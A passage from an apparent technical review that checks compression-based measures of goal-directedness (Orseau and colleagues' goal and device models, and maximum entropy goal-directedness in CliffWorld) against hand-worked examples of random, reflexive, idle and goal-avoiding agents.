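Orseau and colleagues also scored the path with a version of their goal model that lets the target change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). If the target never changes over T steps, the probabilities of keeping it multiply to 1/(T + 1), so allowing changes adds ln(T + 1) nats to the description length, or about 4 nats for 60 steps. One change at step 20 adds another ln 20 = 3.0 nats, plus 1.1 nats to choose among three new targets if they are equally likely. The total is small for an agent that changes its goal once, but an agent that changed it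 at every step would add a few nats each time. Predicting a single move saves at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats, so assigning a new goal to every move can't shorten the description.

The switching model encodes the same path in 30.30 nats, 34.18 fewer than the device model, giving odds of about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of a goal. The triangle is the same in both calculations, but changing whether a goal has to last for the whole record moves the result by almost 62 nats.

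Orseau and colleagues also plot the switching model's probability for each balloon along the path, which shows when the evidence for each target appears. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle seems not to be heading for the magenta balloon, and this becomes clearer from step 10, when it enters a corridor. The probabilities don't yet identify which of the other balloons is the target. After the triangle turns away from the blue balloon, the target is uncertain again until the triangle enters the middle corridor, when the probability concentrates on green. (Their summary of the path names magenta as the first target, which doesn't fit this account. They seem to mean blue.) A record that stopped before the middle corridor would give strong evidence that the triangle had a goal but weak evidence of which one.

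The two goal models also differ in how they handle ε. The switching rule did not work well with the average over all values of ε, so Orseau and colleagues used a mixture of a fixed number of values for the model that switches. They warn that this mixture may do worse after a few hundred steps, but their paths are usually shorter than that. The difference of 62 nats therefore comes from two changes to the model, though the freedom to switch must account for nearly all of it, since averaging over ε adds only a few nats on a path of this length.

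They report results from the switching model for this path only, and they say that switching makes little difference on the others. That is plausible, because specifying that the goal never switches adds little to the description length. But a score can rank agents only if it uses the same goal model for all of them. Otherwise, the tester can add whatever freedom a puzzling path seems to need, and that freedom may also raise the score of an agent built without a goal.

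### Random moves and the missing third option

For the random path, the two models give probabilities of 0.92 for a device and 0.08 for an agent, but both describe the path worse than chance does. Chance takes 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats, 3.0 fewer than the device model and 5.5 fewer than the goal model. On the 99 tabulated decisions, the advantage of chance is 1.4 nats larger.

The 0.92 therefore depends on assuming that a path must come from one model or the other. If uniform chance is a third option and all three have equal prior weight, chance has a probability of about 0.95, the device model 0.05 and the goal model less than 0.01. With 99 decisions, the probability of chance is about 0.99. Adding chance makes no visible difference to the results for the circles or the detour, where the better of the two original models beats chance by more than 16 nats.

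Orseau and colleagues say that random behaviour is difficult to explain either way, and they point to the long codes. They do not present the path as a good example of a device. But their method outputs the probability, and a reader who saw only "0.92 device" would conclude that the triangle was following a reflex.

The device model does worse than chance on the random path because it has to learn the frequencies of moves that have no pattern. The path visits eight contexts, and the model beats chance in only two. When the triangle's last move was up and there was a wall ahead, it happened to go right all four times. The device model encodes those four moves as if they were a reflex, using 3.6 nats, 2.0 fewer than chance. In most of the other contexts, learning the frequencies adds more nats than any such luck removes.

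The goal model is handicapped differently because it can't represent uniform chance exactly on a board where some squares have one best move and others have two. Uniform chance requires an ε of 0.75 on squares with one best move and 0.5 on squares with two. Orseau and colleagues found that the best value for the random path was around 0.6, a compromise that is slightly wrong on every square. The usual definition of epsilon-greedy, in which random steps may include the best move, avoids this problem because setting ε to 1 gives uniform chance everywhere. Orseau and colleagues departed from it so that they could average over ε with a simple formula.

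The device model's win on this path also seems to have been lucky. The formula gives it an average excess over chance of about 7.7 nats on random paths that visit the eight contexts as often as this one did, compared with only 4.4 nats here. The goal model's average excess over 99 moves is at most about 5 nats, as long as no square has more than two best moves. On an average random path, the goal model would therefore beat the device model by nearly 3 nats, or odds of about 15 to 1. This estimate is rough, and individual paths vary by several nats, but it suggests that the two-way choice would classify random agents as goal-directed more often than not, and that the one random path in the paper happened to be an exception.

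### How much the six paths can support

The ranking agrees with intuition. Circling, turning at walls and moving at random are classed as devices, while the straight path and the detour are classed as agents. The path with a change of goal is also classed as an agent once the model allows for such changes. The results for circling and turning at walls matter most for false attribution, because a score that rewarded any regular behaviour would have assigned goals to both. This score did not, because the device model gave a shorter description of each path.

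However, one path per case can't give an error rate, which is easy to overlook when the odds are so large. Odds of 30 million to 1 mean that one model predicts that record far better than the other does, given the assumptions of both. They don't measure how often the score would be right about other agents that turn at walls, on other boards or from other starting squares. In a different maze, the same reflex might lead the triangle along a shortest route to a balloon.

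The experimenter chose the moves, so the cases may also be cleaner than real behaviour. A person who draws a path to illustrate wall-following will draw one that is easy to recognise. Writing programs to navigate this maze would have been just as easy, and they could have produced thousands of paths whose origin was certain.

The result also depends heavily on the short list of goals. The triangle's actual target was one of only four candidate balloons, so identifying it took at most 1.39 nats. With 100 equally likely goals, this penalty would rise by up to ln 25 = 3.2 nats, and the lead on the straight path could shrink from 6.85 to about 3.6 nats. With around 3,800 goals, the lead could disappear. An observer who doesn't know what the triangle might want could easily face that many possibilities. If any set of squares may be a target, twelve squares already give 4,096, although many of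 those sets would predict the same moves as the magenta balloon, so the true penalty would be smaller.

The list of goals and the class of devices are both part of what Abel and colleagues call the reference frame. We can still check how much the results would change under reasonable alternatives. Orseau and colleagues report one such comparison, between the models with and without switching, and the two give opposite answers.

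The test contains no learned agent, so it can't show whether the score works when an agent's mistakes have a pattern. The goal model assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely on each step. But an agent partly trained by reinforcement learning may make the same mistake every time it reaches a certain corner, and a planner with a wrong map may follow a perfect route to the wrong place. Both would count as unreliability under the goal model. The device model learns repeated responses, so it might predict such an agent better than the goal model, even though the agent was pursuing the balloon.

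## Measuring predictive gain on optimal and noisy policies

MacDermott and colleagues tested whether MEG correctly ranks agents that pursue the same goal with different skill, which the hand-drawn paths of Orseau and colleagues could not show. They used policies computed by a program, first adding noise to an optimal policy and then making the goal easier to reach.

### How MEG models an agent with a goal

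The entropy of a policy is the average code length of its moves, and it is highest when the policy moves uniformly at random. Many policies can collect the same average reward. MEG models an agent at that skill level with the highest-entropy one, because a more regular policy would add assumptions that the reward doesn't justify. MEG has one such model for every level of reward an agent can reach, so even a clumsy agent can count as goal-directed.

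In a Markov decision process, these models are the softened optimal policies from the mouse example, one for each value of the rationality parameter β. For an agent that chooses among |A| actions at each decision,

MEG = max over β of E{ Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/|A|)] }

The sum is over all decisions in a run, and E is the average over the agent's own runs. π_β(a | s) is the probability that the soft policy assigns to the agent's action a in state s. MEG is therefore the expected gain in log-probability over chance, in nats, with the best-fitting β.

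MEG is only partly a compression score, since it doesn't count the bits needed to specify the goal and β.

MEG adapts maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe as the most popular way to infer a reward from demonstrations. That method fits the reward and has no separate β, so if a tester gave it a known reward instead, the result would depend on the reward's units. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 if the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1, but −0.018 if both numbers double. MEG avoids this because doubling the reward halves the best β.

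### Scoring against a known reward

The program starts with a guess for β and uses soft value iteration, which works backwards from the last decision. At the last decision, the value of each action is its expected reward. The value of a state is (1/β) ln Σ exp(β × action value), which approaches the value of the best action as β grows. One decision earlier, an action's value is the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, and so on back to the start. The soft policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × action value).

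Next, the program compares the average reward of the agent with that of the soft policy. It raises β if the agent collects more and lowers it if the agent collects less. This works because the slope of the saving is exactly the difference between the two:

slope with respect to β = E(agent's reward) − E(soft policy's reward)

The saving peaks at a single value of β, where the two rewards match. For an optimal agent the best β is infinite, so the program only approaches the final score from below. For an agent that does worse than chance, the best β is negative.

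The slope formula implies that two agents with the same average reward have the same known-reward MEG, however different their moves are, though MacDermott and colleagues don't say so. At β = 0 the soft policy is uniform, so the saving is zero for every agent. As β moves away from zero, the saving changes at a rate that depends on the agent only through its average reward. Known-reward MEG therefore measures how far from random an agent has to be to earn its average reward. For example, a mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, as a coin-tossing mouse does, so its MEG is zero even though its moves are perfectly predictable.

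### Fitting a reward at the same time

If the tester doesn't know the reward, a neural network can assign one to each state, and the program adjusts the network together with β. In the gridworld tests, the network had one hidden layer of 256 units. The adjustment raises the reward of squares the agent visits more often than the soft policy does, and lowers the reward of squares it visits less often.

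MacDermott and colleagues adapted this procedure from imitation, an open-source library of algorithms that learn from demonstrations. The library's version stops when the two sets of visit counts agree to within 0.001 on every square, when the gradient becomes tiny, or after a default limit of 1,000 rounds.

The argument about average reward also applies here, with visit counts in place of average reward. The only part of the agent's behavior that affects the fitted score is how often it visits each square on average. The score measures how far from random an agent must be to visit the squares that often. Since the visit counts determine the reward collected, the fitted score should never be lower than the known-reward score if the network can represent the known reward and the program finds the best fit. The program may find a good reward but miss the best one, so MacDermott and colleagues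 treat its result as a lower bound.

### Why random agents score zero

For n decisions, MEG lies between 0 and n × ln|A|. It reaches the maximum if the agent follows the only optimal policy, because the soft policy then predicts every move with certainty.

By definition, the saving can't be negative, because setting β to 0 always matches chance. If the agent moves uniformly at random, no other β or reward predicts it better, so the saving is zero.

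A uniformly random policy must therefore score zero, so measuring a zero in an experiment only confirms that the program works. The same is true of an agent that can't influence the reward, because MacDermott and colleagues also prove that it scores zero.

The maximum MEG grows with the number of decisions, so a MEG value means little without the length of the run. Users can set this length freely in CliffWorld, the gridworld that MacDermott and colleagues used. It is 8 decisions in an example in imitation's *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning (MCE IRL)* and 40 in one in imitation's *Learn a Reward Function using Maximum Conditional Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. With four actions, the upper bounds on MEG are 11.1 and 55.5 nats.

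### Noisy policies in CliffWorld

CliffWorld here has 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, but the squares between them are a cliff. The goal square gives a reward of +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1. With probability 0.3, wind moves the agent one square further up than it intended, so walking just below the cliff is risky.

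MacDermott and colleagues scored epsilon-greedy policies with ε from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives their results in nats, followed by two calculated upper bounds on the predictive gain. The bounds come from the agent's own action probabilities, since no model can predict the agent better than those do. They differ in whether a random action can happen to be the best move.

| ε | Known reward | Fitted reward | Ceiling, slips exclude best move | Ceiling, slips include best move |
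|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.6 | 29.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 2.0 | 0.40 |

The ceilings assume four actions and 28 decisions that affect the reward. The paper doesn't state the length of a run, but its highest score is 37.8 nats. A decision among four actions can add at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats to the score, so reaching 37.8 takes at least 28 decisions. The run must also include a final decision that adds nothing, because the reward depends on the square the agent is in, and the last move comes too late to change it.

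Both scores fall as the noise increases, except that the known-reward score rises from 0.001 at an ε of 0.8 to 0.008 at 0.9. This rise would be correct, rather than a small error in the ranking, if slips exclude the best move, as they do for Orseau and colleagues, because the agent is then closest to random at an ε of 0.75.

The reported scores support this reading. Near uniform randomness, the known-reward score should grow with the square of the distance from it. If slips exclude the best move, that distance triples from 0.05 to 0.15 as ε rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the score should increase about ninefold, which is close to the reported eightfold increase. If slips could include the best move, the distance would halve and the score should fall to about a quarter. The fitted scores also stay close to the first ceiling up to an ε of 0.5, where they are far below the second.

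At 0.9 the fitted score is only 0.091 out of a possible 2.0. That agent avoids one move in each square and chooses equally often among the other three. Its visit counts may be close to those of a random agent, and the fitted score can't detect a regularity that doesn't change the visit counts.

The ranking is weak evidence for MEG. Known-reward MEG rises with average reward for any agent that does better than chance, so it ranks noisy agents in the right order whenever noise lowers their reward. Sorting the agents by average reward would give the same order.

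### Uniform slips beside a cliff

At an ε of 0.1, the agent makes the best move nine times out of ten, but its known-reward score is only 2.4, about a tenth of the ceiling. Under the soft policy, the probability of a move falls exponentially with the reward it loses, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent steps off the cliff as often as it makes a harmless detour.

Suppose an agent chooses once among four moves. The best loses nothing, two others lose 1 point each, and the fourth goes over the cliff and loses 20. The agent makes each wrong move one time in thirty, so it loses 22/30 = 0.73 points on average. The soft policy with the same average loss has a β of about 0.21. It makes the best move 38 percent of the time, each 1-point mistake 31 percent, and the 20-point mistake 0.6 percent.

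The rare falls lose so many points that the agent earns no more than a careless agent that pays attention only to the cliff. The soft policy saves 0.26 nats on this decision, although a model that knew the agent's true probabilities would save 0.95. Raising β would predict the best move better, but each fall would then take far more nats to encode. A β of 3.3 would fit the agent if every mistake lost 1 point, but at that β a single fall would take about 66 nats.

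The fitted reward can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to penalize the cliff as heavily as the true reward does. If it penalizes all mistakes about equally, a single β fits them all. That would explain why the fitted score at an ε of 0.1 is 26.1, close to the ceiling. Because the fitted reward can differ from the true one in this way, a high fitted score doesn't show that the agent pursues the reward its maker chose.

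Unequal penalties for mistakes explain why the known-reward score is lower, but probably not why it is as low as 2.4. Twenty-eight decisions like the one above would save 7.4 nats in total. Many decisions in CliffWorld should also be easier to predict than that one, because a run doesn't end at the goal. In the worked example from the imitation library, on a grid with 7 columns, every sampled run lasts the full 40 steps and the best one earns 334 points, from 34 steps at +10 and 6 at −1. Once the agent has reached the goal, a slip that takes it away loses 11 points a step, or 20 on the cliff, and a single β can handle penalties that similar.

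The other scores in the column also make the jump suspicious. The known-reward score increases by a factor of 1.6 when ε falls from 0.2 to 0.1. Another increase by that factor would bring it to about 4 for the noiseless policy, but MacDermott and colleagues report 37.8 for an optimal policy in their second experiment. A steeper rise near zero noise is normal, since the ceiling rises by about 12 nats as ε falls from 0.1 to 0, but this rise would be 35 nats.

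The two experiments may have used different settings, or the adjustment of β may have stopped too early in the first one, which would make its scores too low. The paper gives its learning settings only in the code and reports no result for ε = 0 in the noise experiment. Running that case would be a simple check, because the score has to be 37.8 if the settings match. Until someone does, a tester shouldn't treat the fall from 37.8 to 2.4 as the effect of 10 percent noise.

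### Optimal policies for easier goals

In the second experiment, every agent is optimal and only the task changes. MacDermott and colleagues extended the goal from the top right corner to 2, 3 and 4 squares along both the top row and the right-hand column. They ran the fitted version several times from different starting networks, and the table gives the mean and spread.

| Goal length | Known reward (nats) | Fitted reward (nats) |
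|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

For an optimal agent, the known-reward score is the maximum entropy of any policy minus the maximum entropy of an optimal one. It measures how much freedom an agent gives up by acting optimally. With a single goal square, few moves are equally good, so an optimal agent has little freedom. With several, the agent can move among them without losing reward, so doing well is weaker evidence that it is trying to. MacDermott and colleagues explain the fall from 37.8 to 16.8 the same way.

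They describe the score as decreasing as the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 for the longest goal. No theorem rules this out, and the increase is small enough for either of two explanations. A new goal square can give the agent more freedom once it arrives, but it can also reduce the agent's freedom by making one route strictly better than another that used to tie with it. Alternatively, the program could be responsible, since it only approaches an optimal agent's score from below and may have stopped at different distances from the limit.

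The fitted score hardly changes with the size of the goal. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the optimal policy goes to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower reward that pays only for those squares describes it just as well. Fewer policies do well on the narrower reward, so doing well on it counts for more. Their maps of where the agent spends its time support this, since the agent keeps to one part of the region when the goal is longest.

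But the gap between the two scores comes only from choices that the true reward doesn't determine. Reaching a goal square sooner earns more points, so the true reward already predicts an early arrival. It can't predict which of several equally good moves the agent makes after that. For the longest goal, the fitted reward saves another 16.5 nats by predicting these moves.

This regularity may come from the planning program. If a planner always takes the first move on its list when several are equally good, its agent will appear to prefer certain goal squares. A planner that broke ties as randomly as possible would remove the gap, because its entropy would keep the fitted score from exceeding the known-reward score. The narrower goal may therefore come from the planner's tie-breaking rule, and whether that counts as a goal depends on how specifically goals should be described, a question Rajcic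 and Søgaard raised.

For the single goal square, the fitted score (34.3) is lower than the known-reward score (37.8). If the network can represent the true reward, the program must have failed to find a better fit. The spread of 2.6, the widest in the table, suggests that the result depends on the starting network. A tester who knows the training reward should compute both scores and use the higher one as the lower bound.

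### What the fitted reward does and doesn't identify

The worked example from imitation shows how different a fitted reward can be from the true one. On the grid with 7 columns, an agent that is soft-optimal for the true reward earns 325 points on average. The network's reward leads to almost the same visit counts and the same average score. Yet the network's reward is nearly as high on the squares just below the top row as on the top row, because the wind will soon blow the agent upwards from there.

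The set of rewards available to the program also matters. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of the two coordinates, the resulting agent earns only 116 points. A poor fit of this kind would lower the fitted MEG even of an agent that performs well.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the distant one, provided that all rewards on each are allowed. An agent that steers towards next week's outcome must therefore also appear to steer towards tomorrow's. A tester doesn't have to look far ahead to find evidence of a goal, but can't use the highest score to distinguish a final goal from a step on the way to it.

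### Charging for the fitted reward

Suppose a tester describes the reward with a simple code that uses one bit per square to record whether the square has a reward, or 40 bits for the whole grid. The fitted score at an ε of 0.1 is 26.1 nats, or 37.7 bits, per run, so the total saving would exceed those 40 bits from the second run onward. At an ε of 0.5 this would take 10 runs, and at 0.9 about 305. The true description length could be higher, since the network's rewards can take more than two values.

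The narrower goal takes far fewer bits to specify. The longest goal region contains seven squares if the corner counts once, so specifying which ones the agent prefers takes at most 7 bits. Predicting the choices that the true reward leaves open saves 16.5 nats, or 23.8 bits, per run. If a simple choice among those squares predicts the moves as well as the network's reward does, a score that subtracted the bits needed to specify the goal would therefore still be higher for the narrower goal after a single run.

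Such a penalty matters less in CliffWorld than it would with a few recorded runs, because the program has the agent's full policy and can spread the penalty over any number of runs. The protection against overfitting comes from allowing rewards only on squares. Neither CliffWorld experiment included a reflex agent or one with an arbitrary fixed move for each square, so they don't show how well that restriction prevents false attribution.

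## Trivial and degenerate policies that look goal-directed

Policies even simpler than the circling and wall-turning paths in Orseau et al. can get high scores. The cases below are hypothetical, but readers can work out most of the scores by hand from the published formulas.

### A walker that always goes right

Suppose the triangle starts in the middle of a long, straight corridor. One balloon is beyond the right end, and the other three are far to the left. The triangle's program moves it right at every step, whatever is in front of it.

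All 20 moves so far are best moves for the balloon on the right. If that balloon is the goal, the goal model of Orseau and colleagues gives these moves a probability of 1/21. Multiplying by the balloon's weight of 1/4 gives 1/84, or 4.43 nats. The other balloons add almost nothing, because each would require 20 mistakes in a row.

The device model has met a single context 20 times, with a last move to the right and an empty cell ahead. Its probability is 3! × 20!/23! = 1/1,771, or 7.48 nats. The goal model wins by 3.05 nats, so the score calls this reflex an agent with probability 0.95. For T steps,

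odds in favour of a goal = (T + 2)(T + 3) / 24

The odds favour a goal from the third step and reach 438 to 1 after 100 steps. But the later steps add no new evidence, because a planner heading for the balloon would make the same moves.

The odds grow because the device model has three free numbers to learn in this context, while the goal model has only one, its error rate. However, Orseau and colleagues' verbal description of a device is a fixed table that the system follows except for some fraction of errors, which would take only one free number per context. If the formula matched this description and gave equal weights to the four possible table entries, it would also give 1/84. The odds would then stay even for any number of steps, which is correct for a record that fits both explanations equally well.

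For simplicity, the calculation assumes that the triangle starts facing right. If the first step belonged to a context of its own, the device model would take 8.73 nats and do even worse. The calculation also assumes that the triangle stops before a balloon is directly in front of it, and that moves into the corridor's side walls count as mistakes.

This kind of accident is common in corridors. If each of four balloons is equally likely to be on either side of the walker, at least one is ahead of it 15 times out of 16. Training can produce the same fixed behavior, for example when an agent learns to run right in a game where the reward is always on the right.

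### Moving the balloon

A second run shows that the triangle moves right by reflex. The tester moves the right-hand balloon to the left of the start, and the triangle again goes right for 20 steps, though every move is now a mistake whichever balloon is taken as its goal.

The verdict changes after one wrong move. The goal model has learned from 20 best moves that the triangle is very reliable, so it gives the first wrong move a probability of only 1/66, while the device model gives it 7/8. The device model is then ahead by 1.0 nats, and by 4.4 nats after a second wrong move.

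Over both runs together, the goal model takes 47.94 nats and the device model takes 9.42, a difference of 38.5. The difference is this large because the goal model uses the same error rate for both runs. If it can learn a new error rate for the second run, it takes 29.4 nats, which is still 20 more than the device model. Letting the error rate change allows for a strange goal, in which the triangle reliably approaches the balloon in one run and reliably avoids it in the next.

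A planner that follows the moved balloon gets the opposite result. All 40 of its moves are best moves, so the goal model takes 5.10 nats. The device model needs two contexts and takes at least 14.96 nats, which gives odds of about 19,000 to 1 in favour of a goal. The tester should start the triangle facing the same way in both runs. Otherwise, the rule "keep going the way you are facing" would also explain the planner's moves.

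The test has a loophole if the corridor allows only two moves, left and right. A triangle that always makes the wrong move is then as predictable as one that always makes the right move, because there is only one wrong move. Over the two runs, the goal model takes 4.00 nats, on the assumption that the triangle is avoiding one of the three balloons that were on the left all along. The device model takes 3.71. The test hardly separates the two explanations, even though the triangle ignored the balloon that moved.

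Moving the balloon doesn't lower a fitted MEG score either if the reward depends on which square the walker is on, because a reward for the square at the right-hand end predicts the walker's moves perfectly in both runs. To show that this walker only looks goal-directed, the tester has to change what its moves do.

### Rewards that copy the agent's moves

The goal model of Orseau and colleagues can only use goals from the balloon list, so a goal can't be made up to fit each agent. Fitted MEG instead searches a whole class of rewards. If that class includes rewards on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a language model scored on the text it outputs. We would learn little from a high score, because a reward for producing exactly that text is always available.

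The proposed fix of keeping actions out of the reward is weaker than it seems, because states contain information about actions. In a gridworld without wind, any two successive squares reveal the move between them, unless the agent bumped into a wall. A reward on pairs of squares can therefore encode a policy almost as well as a reward on actions. The general definition of MEG allows rewards that depend jointly on any set of variables, including the whole sequence of squares. The CliffWorld experiments avoided this problem by giving each individual square a fixed reward.

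Even when rewards are assigned to single squares, an agent without a goal can look goal-directed. Suppose an agent has one arbitrary move fixed for each square. Each time it enters a new square, there is a one in four chance that the move fixed there sends it straight back, after which it paces between those two squares forever. A reward on those two squares makes this pacing the only optimal policy. The table shows how much of the maximum MEG score four goalless agents would get if the fitting program found the best reward. The scores are for a grid without wind, with the second and third agents staying away from the walls.

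| Agent | Reward on actions | Reward on pairs of squares | Reward on single squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary move for each square | All | All, unless it hits a wall | Depends on the loop it falls into |
| Pacing between two squares | All | All | All |
| Circling a block of four squares | All | All | About half |
| Pressing against a corner | All | Half | Half |

The circling agent scores about half because the reward is the same on all four squares, so the agent would get as much reward by circling the other way or turning back at any step. Knowing the reward therefore doesn't help predict which of the two good moves comes next. In a corner, two different moves leave the agent where it is, so the score halves for a similar reason.

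Penalizing the reward's length has a different effect, because a reward that copies an arbitrary table needs as many bits as the table, and usually neither can be shortened. The online essay *Goals and short descriptions* relies on the fact that most lookup tables are incompressible, which follows from a counting argument. A table that assigns one of four moves to each of n squares takes 2n bits, and there are fewer than 2 to the power 2n − 10 programs shorter than 2n − 10 bits. Fewer than one table in 1,000 can therefore have a description that saves more than 10 bits.

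But, as in the earlier example with ten states, the penalty reduces the saving to zero only if the goal-free model can also use a table. Compared with chance alone, the saving keeps growing as the record gets longer.

The two fixes also fail on different agents that do have goals. A reward defined on positions can't express goals about actions, such as a robot's goal of using its motors as little as possible. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be misleadingly low if the tester leaves out the variable that the agent cares about. A length penalty allows goals about actions, but it lowers an agent's score if its goal takes many bits to describe, such as visiting a long list of squares.

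It seems best to use both fixes and to check them on a few hundred agents with arbitrary tables. The tester should score each agent with rewards on actions, then on pairs of squares, then on single squares. If the scores stay high as the rewards become more restricted, the restriction is not working.

### Agents that stay put

In CliffWorld, an agent that always tries to move left never leaves its starting position. It starts in the top left corner, where the edges of the grid block any move up or left, and the wind only blows upwards.

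A fitted reward function could assign reward only to the corner. Moving up and moving left are then equally good, so the soft policy gives each a probability of 1/2. This saves ln 2 = 0.69 nats per decision, or 19.4 nats over the 28 decisions assumed earlier. In the published results, the planner that acted at random on 20 percent of its steps got a fitted score of 17.4. The idle agent would score higher, even though it never moved and the planner was heading for the goal.

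The idle agent's score is positive even when it is computed with the known reward. The idle agent loses 1 point per step, while a random agent next to the cliff keeps stepping onto squares where it loses 10 and rarely crosses the nine columns to the goal, so the idle agent earns more than the random agent. It avoids the cliff, which is part of the objective, but only because it does nothing.

Many other gridworlds have a "stay" action. On a square away from the walls, staying is the only optimal action for a reward on that square, so an agent that never moves gets the maximum fitted score there.

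Counting the bits needed to specify the reward hardly helps, because naming one of 40 squares takes 5.3 bits and the corner reward saves 28 bits per run. Comparing against a goal-free model that can repeat one move does help. The instruction "always press left" takes 2 bits and predicts every move, so it saves 54 of the 56 bits that random guessing needs, compared with fewer than 23 for the reward. The device model of Orseau and colleagues has no such built-in instruction, but it learns the habit quickly and needs 8.4 nats to encode 28 repeated moves in one context.

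A different approach is to ask how hard it is to do as well as the agent does. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure on this principle. With C for complexity, which in the simplest version is the length of the shortest program,

goal-directedness = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(reward) − C(beliefs)

"At least as well" means earning at least as much of the reward as the agent does, under the given beliefs about the environment. The measure uses the reward and beliefs that give the largest result.

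A very short policy can't score much above zero, whatever reward the tester tries. The policy does at least as well as itself, so the first term can't exceed the policy's own complexity. If "always press left" takes 2 bits, the score is at most 2 bits, and the bits needed to describe the reward and beliefs reduce it further. The score can't fall far below zero either, because a constant reward takes very few bits to describe and every policy does equally well on it. The same argument applies to the walker that always goes right and the agent that circles a block.

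A reward that copies an arbitrary table does not raise the score either, because its complexity is nearly the same as the policy's and the two terms cancel. To score high, an agent has to do well on a simple reward that only complicated policies can satisfy.

In the corridor, this measure gives a real planner a score near zero, because "always go right" reaches the balloon just as quickly. That seems right for evidence from such an easy board, but the tester therefore has to put planners on harder ones. If complexity is only program length, harder boards can't raise the score much above the length of the planning method, because a program that contains the method, a map and the reward is itself a policy that does as well as the planner. Kosoy's version for limited computers also counts computing resources, so a short program can still be complex if it needs a long search.

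No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, but a tester can still compare an agent with simple policies. Before attributing a goal to the agent, the tester can run every constant policy and a few thousand short reflex policies, and record how much reward each earns. If one of them earns as much reward as the agent, the agent's reward is weak evidence of a goal in that environment.

### Agents that avoid their goal

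The mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 nats. A mouse that always runs away from it has the same score, because a negative rationality parameter makes the worst move the most likely one. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely an agent's result is to be accidental, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident.

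That defence is convincing when the aim is to find out whether an agent has some goal, since a mouse that reliably flees from cheese does seem to want something. But the unsigned score is a poor choice for checking agents whose objective is known. If a programmer reverses the sign of the reward by mistake, the trained agent may skilfully avoid the target and still get a perfect score for pursuing it.

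MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving MEG a negative sign for agents that earn less than they would by chance. The fleeing mouse then scores −0.69, and a mouse that goes the right way one time in five scores −0.19. The score doesn't jump where the sign changes, because MEG is zero there.

The sign is useful only when the tester knows the reward. If the class of rewards contains the negative of every reward, as it does when any square can have any number, the fitting program can describe avoiding one reward as pursuing its negative. "Avoids the cheese" and "seeks the square without cheese" are then the same goal. The sign also doesn't flag the idle agent in CliffWorld, because that agent earns more than chance.

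Orseau and colleagues allow avoidance differently, by letting the error rate go up to 1. This is a mild problem with four moves, because their avoiding agent picks at random among the three wrong moves, so the model can't predict it well. But it caused the loophole in the corridor, where there are only two moves. Capping the error rate at 0.5, where the agent is no worse than chance, closes the loophole. The goal model then takes 30.4 nats for the two runs instead of 4.00, and the device model wins by nearly 27 nats.

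A tester who wants to detect avoidance can add goals such as "stay away from the red balloon" to the list and give them their own weights. The tester can then tell from the score which kind of goal was found.

### Why simplicity can't separate a planner from its reward

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that avoidance is one case of a wider problem. They suppose an observer knows an agent's whole policy and wants to split it into a reward and a planner. A planner here is any function that turns a reward into a policy, so it includes the agent's biases and mistakes as well as its competence.

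Without further assumptions, any reward at all fits the policy. The observer can always pair it with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the observed policy anyway. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that three useless pairs are about as simple as any pair can be:

- A planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.
- A greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward that copies the policy.
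- A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that copying reward.

The proof starts from any pair that fits. Applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of program turn the policy into each of the useless pairs. Each useless pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair that fits, even if the shortest is the true one. The constant depends on the programming language, and the result holds for languages in which those few lines are short.

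The same reasoning applies to the negative of the true reward. If a planner and a reward fit the policy, the reversed planner and the negated reward also fit it, and reversing both barely lengthens the description. For example, a rational mouse that likes cheese makes the same moves as a mouse that hates cheese but always picks the worst action by its own preferences.

Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that any reasonable account of a person's preferences is considerably more complex than the useless pairs. They argue that human biases take a lot of information to specify. For example, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account has to include the size of that difference. They call this part of the argument mostly qualitative.

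The conjecture doesn't extend to the hand-coded planners in a test panel. A shortest-route search with a named target takes perhaps a page of code, and on a large board it may well be the shortest way to produce the policy. The theorem still applies, but it implies that the true planner-reward pair is about as short as the useless ones. A tester who let the planner and the reward vary freely would therefore have no good reason to choose the true pair, even for an agent this simple.

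Compression scores avoid the tie by fixing the type of planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues assume best moves with independent errors, and MacDermott and colleagues assume a soft-optimal policy. Each is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a "normative assumption", a belief about what counts as roughly rational behaviour that can't come from observation alone. Fixing the planner type excludes the planner that ignores its reward but not a reward that copies the policy, which is why the scores need the other protections. Allowing a negative rationality parameter also permits the reversed planner again.

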